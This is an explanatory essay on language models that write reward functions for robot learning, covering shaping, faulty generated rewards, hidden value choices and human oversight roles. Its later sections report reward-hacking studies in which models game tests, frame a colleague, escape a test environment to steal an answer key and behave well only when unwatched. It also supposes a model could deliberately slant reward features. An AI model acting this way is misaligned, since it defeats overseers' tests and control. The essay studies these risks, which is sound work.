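### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

One kind of bonus is safe from flooding by construction. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

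bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. For the coffee robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the table in metres. Leaving out discounting, a step that brings the robot a metre closer pays 1, and a step that takes it a metre further away costs 1. If the robot walks back and forth, it earns nothing. A bonus that pays 1 for each metre of approach and charges nothing for retreat would make walking back and forth endlessly profitable. In a well-known experiment from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in a loop.

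The reason the best policy stays the same is that the payments cancel. Over a whole trajectory with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When the bonuses along a route are added up, every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. If the potential counts as 0 wherever the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did. Two routes from the same start therefore receive the same total bonus, and the bonus doesn't change which one is better. It can still speed up learning, because the robot gets feedback at each step on whether it is getting closer to the goal.

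In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based bonuses do not change which policy is best. They also proved a partial converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other bonus, apart from rescaling the reward, may change the best policy. They traced several known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of other forms. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with those potentials added to its estimates of how good each action is. The bonus therefore works like a first guess, which experience can correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

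The bonuses that language models usually write have no such guarantee, even after the repair for flooding. For example, Haiku's version gives a one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key. A potential-based version would also give this bonus but subtract it when the episode ends. Haiku's version doesn't subtract it, so if the door were already open, the agent might still make a detour for a key it doesn't need.

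The guarantee preserves only the best policy under the original reward, so a robot whose reward has no term for tilt will tilt the cup with or without shaping. It also requires the original reward to be separate from the shaping terms. If a model writes one formula that mixes the goal with hints about how to reach it, no one can tell which policy the hints should preserve.

### The right quantities in the wrong formula

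A reward function can measure the right things, run without errors and still be wrong. Cao and colleagues, whose method adds a learned correction to a written reward, print one that GPT-5 wrote for a simulated two-legged walker. The prompt asked for the robot "to walk normally" and included the simulator's source code, which gives a walking speed of 1 metre per second and a standing height of 1.2 metres. GPT-5 returned

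reward = exp(−½((speed − 1)/0.25)²) + 0.5 × uprightness + 0.5 × height term,

where the last two terms reach their maximum when the robot stands straight. The benchmark's own reward multiplies a posture term by one that rises with speed until 1 metre per second and then stays flat. For a robot with perfect posture, the two formulas pay the following shares of their maximum:

| Speed (metres per second) | GPT-5's reward | Benchmark's reward |
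|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5's formula has two faults. First, a robot that stands still gets half the maximum reward, and speeding up to 0.25 metres per second adds almost nothing, so a robot early in training has little incentive to start walking. Second, the formula penalises speeds above 1 metre per second, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second gets the same reward as one standing still. The second fault is arguable, since a person who asked for normal walking might not want a run. The benchmark doesn't count it as a mistake, and the prompt didn't specify whether running was acceptable.

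Learning the weights from comparisons would fix only part of this. A larger weight on the speed term would make standing still less attractive, but with any positive weight the term would still decrease at speeds above 1 metre per second, because the feature itself has the wrong shape. In the experiments, learning on the locomotion tasks was slower with GPT-5's reward than with a simple hand-written penalty for leaning over, but GPT-5's rewards gave the best results on the robot-arm tasks.

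### When to trust a reward during training

How good a reward looks can also depend on how much the policy has already learned. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate rewards at several points in training. At each point, it copies the current policy, trains one copy briefly on each reward, and scores the copies on the same measure of success. Because the copies start out identical, differences in their scores come mostly from the rewards.

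In a test with three candidate rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, the rankings early in training were unstable or favoured a reward for rough progress. Later, a reward closer to the actual goal won consistently. A weak policy rarely reaches the situations in which the rewards differ, so its results can't show which is better. The method, RHyVE, keeps the current reward if repeated comparisons disagree or the margin is small. If an early winner gives way to a stable later one, RHyVE trains on the first and then switches to the second.

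| Training on the cabinet task | Best score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match RHyVE's costs | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the rough reward, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The timing of the switch mattered a lot, and results varied widely between the eight runs. With rewards that a language model had written, the short warm-up raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Wu and colleagues' other results were uninformative because every method reached the top score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task. The evidence that switching helps therefore comes from one task, but it is still a good reason not to discard a generated reward after a very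 short trial. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect of trial length on KeyCorridor, where trials of 500 episodes led to 40% success and trials of 800 led to 100%, with three runs each.

### How often experts get it wrong

Reward design is hard for human experts too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who use reinforcement learning professionally, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world in which the agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and the water is in a different corner. The reward had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

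Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. They tended to rate how good each situation was, and forgot that the agent adds the ratings up. Reward flooding occurs, for example, if someone gives 1 for not being hungry, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both. Each number seems sensible, but an agent that leaves the water to eat gains 0.1 per step for about ten steps, until it gets thirsty, and then loses 0.9 per step on the walk back. The corners are at least three steps apart, so the trip loses more reward than it gains, and the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry.

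In addition, 68% of the experts wrote overfit rewards, which worked with the training algorithm or settings the expert had used but did worse with others. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of possible rewards for this task by the policies they produced, and the rankings under one algorithm or setting were largely unrelated to those under another. Systems that let a language model try many rewards and keep the best one can overfit in the same way. Cardenoso and Caarls retested their winning rewards with four new random seeds. For the quadcopter and the cabinet-opening arm, some rewards did very well with the seed used in the search but less well with the others. They point out that this is a problem for reusing the reward, but not for getting one good policy.

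Published reward functions have similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training simulated or real cars. In 13 of them, and arguably two more, the reward depended on how the car drove as well as on the results, for instance with a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

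These numbers don't show whether people or language models make errors more often, because nobody gave both the same tasks under the same conditions. But a language model can write far more candidate rewards than a person would, so even with an error rate similar to an expert's, it would produce many more faulty ones to catch.

### What reading and ranking can catch

Knox and colleagues list eight checks for a reward function, most of which need no training. Several amount to reading the code to see whether a term rewards behaviour instead of an outcome, whether two terms measure the same thing and so count it twice, or whether the reward leaves out something that matters. Reading the code works well for finding a per-step bonus or a wrong sign, such as the reversed "force penalty" in one of ICPL's rewards. It works much less well for finding omissions, because the reader has to think of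 the cup's tilt, for example, to notice that no line mentions it.

People also struggle to judge how a reward's terms add up over hundreds of steps just by reading it. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down two trajectories, one of which people would clearly prefer, and checking that the reward ranks them the same way. Two made-up trajectories are enough to show the problem with the step-forward bonus, under which circling earns 6 points and reaching the goal earns 1.8. They also show the problem with GPT-5's walking reward, which gives the same score to a robot standing still and one moving briskly.

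Ranking pairs can still miss a reward that encourages too much risk. If the coffee robot loses 0.2 per second and 20 for a spill, the reward correctly ranks a slow, clean trip above a spill. But a hurried movement that saves 2 seconds gains 0.4, so the robot will accept any chance of a spill below 0.4/20, or 2%. The owner may think one spill in every 50 trips is far too many. Another check is to calculate this break-even point and compare it with the risk people would accept.

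Choosing which trajectories to rank is harder. For the feeding robot, nobody would have thought to include a trajectory with the spoon behind the patient's head. Ranking more pairs helps, but the Gran Turismo filter needed about 100 pairs to be reliable. Testing whether a policy can learn from the reward takes a training run, because neither reading the reward nor ranking trajectories shows this.

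*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no thorough method for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks. It says that traffic is too complicated for one of them, checking whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, to be practical by hand. It suggests starting from programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic situations, which could supply test cases that a designer wouldn't think of.

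## Who decides what counts as good behaviour

A person who ranks the coffee robot's trips settles how much a metre of travel counts against a second near the laptop. If a language model wrote the feature list, the model has already settled that metres and laptops count at all, and perhaps that the tilt of the cup does not. The worry about this arrangement rests on five claims:

1. Training rewards behaviour only for what the features measure.
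2. When a model writes the features, its assumptions settle what they measure.
3. People who only compare outcomes seldom notice what the list leaves out.
4. When models also label behaviour, select the winners and stop the search, their errors may agree, and no independent check remains.
5. The harm grows with the strength of optimisation, and a model with aims of its own could slant the list.

An engineer who writes the list of reward features by hand also makes assumptions and forgets things. So for each claim, the useful question is whether a model does worse than the people it replaces, or fails in ways that are harder to catch.

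### Rewards and the other things that shape behaviour

If no feature measures tilt, no choice of weights can reward a robot for keeping a cup level. But a robot's behaviour doesn't depend only on its reward. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, describes several layers of protection, including reasoning about safety before the robot acts and separate low-level systems for jobs such as avoiding collisions. A gripper that cannot tip would keep the coffee from spilling even if the reward function ignored tilt. However, engineers build such safeguards against hazards they have thought of, and they are more likely to think of collisions than of spilt drinks.

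People also decide what the robot can sense. Zhang and colleagues point out that reward code works best in simulators, where a program can read the state directly. In a real room the relevant quantities are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable. If the coffee robot cannot sense the angle of the cup, it cannot compute a tilt feature, however well a language model writes it. In the Gran Turismo system, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues gave the model a list of the variables it could use, and they acknowledge putting effort into naming and commenting them well. The people who prepare such a list have already done some of the feature specification.

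An agent can also turn down something that its reward function favours. *Reward Function Design*, an essay about future AI systems that learn roughly as brains do, gives the example of the many people who avoid an addictive drug because they foresee the addiction, although taking it would be rewarding. To do this, an agent must plan ahead and evaluate its own future. A small policy trained to move a cup does neither, so the first claim holds almost without qualification for the coffee robot.

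### What the model assumes when nobody says otherwise

In the EARS experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested what reward functions Gemini writes by default. Their prompt described the task and the observations but not what anyone wanted, and they compared the results with those from fuller prompts.

When the hidden reward measured the cost of diabetes treatment, the default reward function scored about one standard error away from a random ranking. With a realistic description of the goals, its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was 0.79. A request for insulin doses probably doesn't suggest cost as the main goal, and a few sentences were enough to correct the assumption. When the hidden reward measured the patient's health, the default scored 0.16, and fuller prompts did not clearly improve on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that even an extremely detailed description often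 produces no better reward function than no description.

The second claim is therefore strongest for whatever the person leaves unsaid, which is a lot. In Gran Turismo, the researchers kept their request vague to avoid imposing their own idea of a good reward, which left GPT-4o to decide what counted as sportsmanship.

A list of reward features that differs from the experts' list isn't necessarily worse. In the same experiments, a generated reward's similarity to the one experts had written for Sophy, the benchmark agent, barely predicted how well its agent raced (a correlation of −0.18). The researchers also made two unusual requests, for an agent that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible. One run of the system was enough for each, although the researchers can't say how close these agents were to the best possible.

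Defenders of these methods can also reply that language models' judgements reflect what most people want. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether a situation or an action is safe, gives some support for this. Some of the questions come from real injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the score is the share of a model's answers that match people's, and the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as a version that Google DeepMind had trained further on such questions. Ordinary language models therefore seem to learn much of what people want without that extra training.

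However, ASIMOV asks a model to judge a situation that someone has already described. Writing a feature list is more like being asked what could go wrong without a scene to look at. A model that would agree that a tilted cup of coffee is a problem may still not list tilt as a feature. Researchers could easily test for this gap by asking a model for features and then showing it trajectories that score the same on those features. ALGAE does something similar by showing GPT-4o the robot's trajectory beside a person's.

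People forget features too. In a small grid world studied by Booth and colleagues, more than half of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV, compares constitutions, its term for sets of written rules for robots. It reports that automatic amendment could improve both human-written and model-generated rules. On the evidence so far, it is hard to argue that people write more complete lists than models do.

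Having a language model rather than engineers choose the reward features does seem to matter when many companies use the same model. Engineers at ten companies will probably forget somewhat different features, so each omission stays in one company's product. If the ten companies use the same model, they may well all omit the same feature, and comparing their products won't reveal the omission.

### Whose values the features carry

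A language model's defaults matter most where people differ. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) had language models complete a sentence about how far a robot should stand from a person, and compared the probabilities of "close", "moderate" and "far" for different descriptions of the person. GPT-3.5 predicted a preference for "far" only for autistic people, while Mistral 7B predicted it for Jewish people and atheists. On other tasks, GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind people as workmates and predicted that people with ADHD would have dirty rooms.

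Both models are old, and the test deliberately put the personal trait into the prompt, but the problem persists in newer models. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) reports that when a vision-language model picks a robot's route through a building, its choice can become unfair if the request contains details such as a person's name, age or nationality.

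Bias is easier to spot in a short list of named features than in a neural reward model. For a bias like GPT-3.5's to enter reward code, some line would have to set a larger distance for autistic people, and anyone reading the code would see it. A neural network could learn the same bias without leaving a readable trace.

But a feature can favour some people without naming anyone. Suppose a care-home robot has to choose between a 20-minute session for three residents and a 10-minute session for one. Two reasonable features give opposite answers:

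| Feature | Group first | Single resident first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes of waiting | 20 | 30 | Group first |
| Longest wait of any resident | 20 | 10 | Single resident first |

If the feature list includes only total waiting time, no penalty on waiting will make the robot go to the single resident first. Choosing between the two lines of code is a moral decision, even though both look equally neutral.

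Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested four language models on choices like this. In their scenarios, a robot must decide whom to help first: five failing students or two, a child or a grandparent, a chief executive or a homeless patient. They wrote the scenarios for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico in each country's language, and collected 57,600 decisions. They compared these with results from the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The preference for saving the larger group, scaled from 0 in the country where it is weakest to 1 where it is strongest, is 0.68 in the United States and 0 in Japan. People in both countries favour the larger group, but Japanese respondents do so less strongly, and a well-calibrated model would reflect that difference.

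The models tracked these differences almost twice as well in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. On choices between many and few, they often picked the larger group so consistently that the differences between countries disappeared. Prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures helped most consistently, while asking the models to reason sometimes made the match worse.

Decisions about car crashes are a poor guide to queuing for a robot's help, as Ng and Kasneci acknowledge, and a national average is not the same as the views of the particular residents. The study also tested models' direct choices rather than the reward features they write. Even so, a model that almost always puts the majority first in its choices will probably write a feature like "total minutes of waiting".

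### What people notice when they watch

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects evidence that people miss many problems in model outputs. In one experiment, reviewers with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In another, people overlooked security flaws in code written with a model's help. In the case closest to robotics, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people judging it saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

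That example also shows how a complete feature list can still fail. If a camera measures spills, the penalty applies only to spills the camera can see. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point about honesty, since a penalty for lying applies in practice only to lies that are caught.

These cases show that people miss errors, but not how often they fail to notice that a robot's reward lacks a feature. A direct test would give people a robot with an incomplete list of reward features, let them compare examples of its behaviour and count how many name the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues' study and the FLEX study came close, but in both the researchers told or showed participants what the robot should do differently.

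People sometimes notice bad behaviour that a measure misses. Researchers have often judged sportsmanship in racing games by how long a car spends in contact with other cars. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues saw some of their agents gain places by cutting corners illegally, so they also measured time spent off the track. The ICPL volunteer who wanted a natural jump rejected a one-legged trick that would have passed a simple measure of height.

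In both cases the fault was visible and happened often. Rare faults are much harder to catch. If the coffee robot spills on one trip in 50, a person who watches 20 trips has a 33% chance of seeing a spill (1 − 0.98²⁰) and would need to watch 149 trips for a 95% chance. Circumstances can also hide a fault, as when the phone was safe only because it lay beside a laptop. With EARS, the person sees only feature totals, not the behaviour itself.

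The third claim is therefore too broad. People who watch behaviour notice common, visible faults and can often describe them, but they rarely notice faults that are uncommon or out of sight. A method that shows them only numbers keeps them from noticing even the common, visible ones.

### When models judge the model's work

Suppose a model leaves tilt off its list of reward features 20% of the time, and a judge watching the robot overlooks a tilted cup 20% of the time. If the two mistakes are unrelated, the omission goes uncaught in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. But if the judge overlooks tilt 90% of the time when the model has also left it out, the omission goes uncaught in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, so the judge catches only a tenth of the omissions. The check's usefulness depends on how often the judge errs in the cases where the model erred, which the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

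Voting doesn't correct errors that all the replies share. When Gemini answers the comparisons in EARS, each answer is the majority of three replies. If each reply is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time when the errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when all three replies are wrong on the same questions. Cardenoso and Caarls's method may have the same problem, because it takes a vote among three measures of success that one model wrote.

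The best robotics evidence on this point is from Gran Turismo, where far fewer agents drove cleanly when a model replaced the human commentator. Without human comments, the performance of the generated rewards also tended to diverge from round to round. The vision-language model that ranked the agents agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. The people had judged from video, but the model agreed with them 71% of the time from driving data alone and 63% from video alone. The model therefore seems to have relied on the same kind of recorded numbers that the reward code uses. If so, it would be weakest at judging the qualities that the reward code cannot measure.

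*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests how systematic such errors can be, though it studied text, not robots. It tested models on pairs of answers that isolate a superficial quality, and the models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of cases. The pairs were meant to expose biases, so this is not a general error rate. The superficial qualities correlated positively with the models' preferences (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). A model with these biases would repeat the same mistake across many labels.

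EARS with model-made labels still beat direct prompting by a wide margin on the health reward for glucose, so using one model in several roles can clearly be useful. However, the model was given a description based on the hidden reward, and when Gemini applied the description of the political reward badly, there was no other judge to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this version as ready for practical use because it needs no person after the description is written. Anyone who uses it that way should at least compare a sample of Gemini's answers with their own.

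Human judges aren't fully independent either. Casper and colleagues note that annotators who follow the same instructions can make the same mistakes, and that paid annotators increasingly pass the work to chatbots. Labels that a company buys as human judgements may therefore come from a model.

### Stronger optimisation and models with aims of their own

Pan and colleagues' epidemic and traffic experiments support the claim that harm grows with optimisation, since larger policies found strategies that smaller ones had missed. *Reward Function Design* argues that, in general, this happens because training keeps adjusting an agent until it fits the reward function too well, including the function's errors and odd cases. One remedy is to stop training early. A half-trained coffee robot may reach the table without having discovered that tilting the cup saves two seconds, but it will also be clumsier.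 The essay argues that stopping after a set time is too crude for the advanced systems it discusses, and warns that milder forms of the remedy have their own problems.

Automated reward design adds a second layer of optimisation, because the reward functions are themselves selected for a high fitness score. If that score ignores tilt and a robot can move faster by tilting, a search through hundreds of reward functions, like Eureka's, will tend to find one that makes the robot tilt. A human designer who tries five versions is less likely to find it.

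A language model with aims of its own could in principle leave out a feature or define one too narrowly to get the result it wanted. The code would look the same if the model had done this by mistake, so reading it could not show whether the choice was deliberate. The faults that researchers have traced in generated robot rewards, such as bonuses given at every step and misread action numbers, have ordinary explanations. Deliberate slanting is a possibility to guard against, but these experiments did not find it. The main protection is a second list of features from another source, which works equally well against mistakes.

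Experiments on language models support this possibility. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. The models learned tricks such as ending the program before the tests could fail it. They also began to misbehave in other ways, but unevenly. One model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others.

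Anthropic later trained a much larger model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew were open to cheating. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key. It had never done so before this training. It appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy.

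None of this carries over directly to a small control policy, because the misconduct seems to spread through internal patterns that only a language model has. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside a model that correspond to a malicious character, and showed that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour strengthens them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model that learns to cheat on code becomes a little more like those characters, and this affects how it behaves in other conversations.

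The policy that moves a robot arm has not been trained on stories. It is often a small network that turns positions into movements, trained from scratch on one task. OpenAI's alignment blog defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The policy that learned to spin its arm in Tien and colleagues' experiment had no such representation. It repeated movements that had scored well, and the fault affected only that task.

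The results may also apply to robots controlled by large language models, such as the Gemini Robotics models, which could in principle contain the same characters. The language model that writes the reward could also have learned during its own training to seek high scores from graders. Eureka's prompt includes a fitness score after every round, which gives such a model a very clear grader, so it might write rewards that raise the score without getting the robot to do the task. This is conjecture, since the experiments used coding tasks and simulated computer networks, but it would be easy to test.

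### Which decisions a person keeps

The methods differ a great deal in how much they leave to the language model in deciding which features to include, which behaviour is better, which candidate to keep, and when the result is good enough.

| Design | Lists the features | Judges behaviour | Picks the winner | Ends the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues' driving study | Engineers | Person | A calculation fits one reward | Researchers, in advance |
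| FLEX | Model, after a person's correction | Person, by correcting and demonstrating | A calculation fits one reward | Person, by having nothing left to correct |
| ICPL | Model | Person | Person | Researchers, in advance |
| Eureka | Model | A formula that people wrote | The same formula | Researchers, in advance |
| Gran Turismo, full system | Model, with a person's comments | Vision-language model | Vision-language model | Researchers, in advance |
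| Gran Turismo, no human comments | Model | Vision-language model | Vision-language model | Researchers, in advance |
| EARS, person answers | Model | Person | A calculation fits one reward | Researchers, in advance |
| EARS, Gemini answers | Model | Model | A calculation fits one reward | Researchers, in advance |

The number of decisions left to a person is a poor measure of their control. In ICPL a person judges and selects videos, while in the full Gran Turismo system a person only comments. But a comment can add a missing feature, which a choice between videos mostly can't. Someone with ten minutes to improve a coffee robot should therefore probably spend them describing what looks wrong.

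The last column deserves more attention than researchers usually give it. When people fix the number of rounds in advance, they decide when the search will end before they have seen any behaviour. Someone could instead decide when to end it by watching the final policy in a room that wasn't used in training, which would add little work compared with the training itself.

Keeping a person in one of these roles also leaves open who that person should be. In the Gran Turismo work, it was one of the researchers. For language models, Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its evaluators partly for agreement with the researchers' judgements. A household robot will most likely learn from its owner's answers, and a visitor who wants it to keep further away has no way to give feedback.
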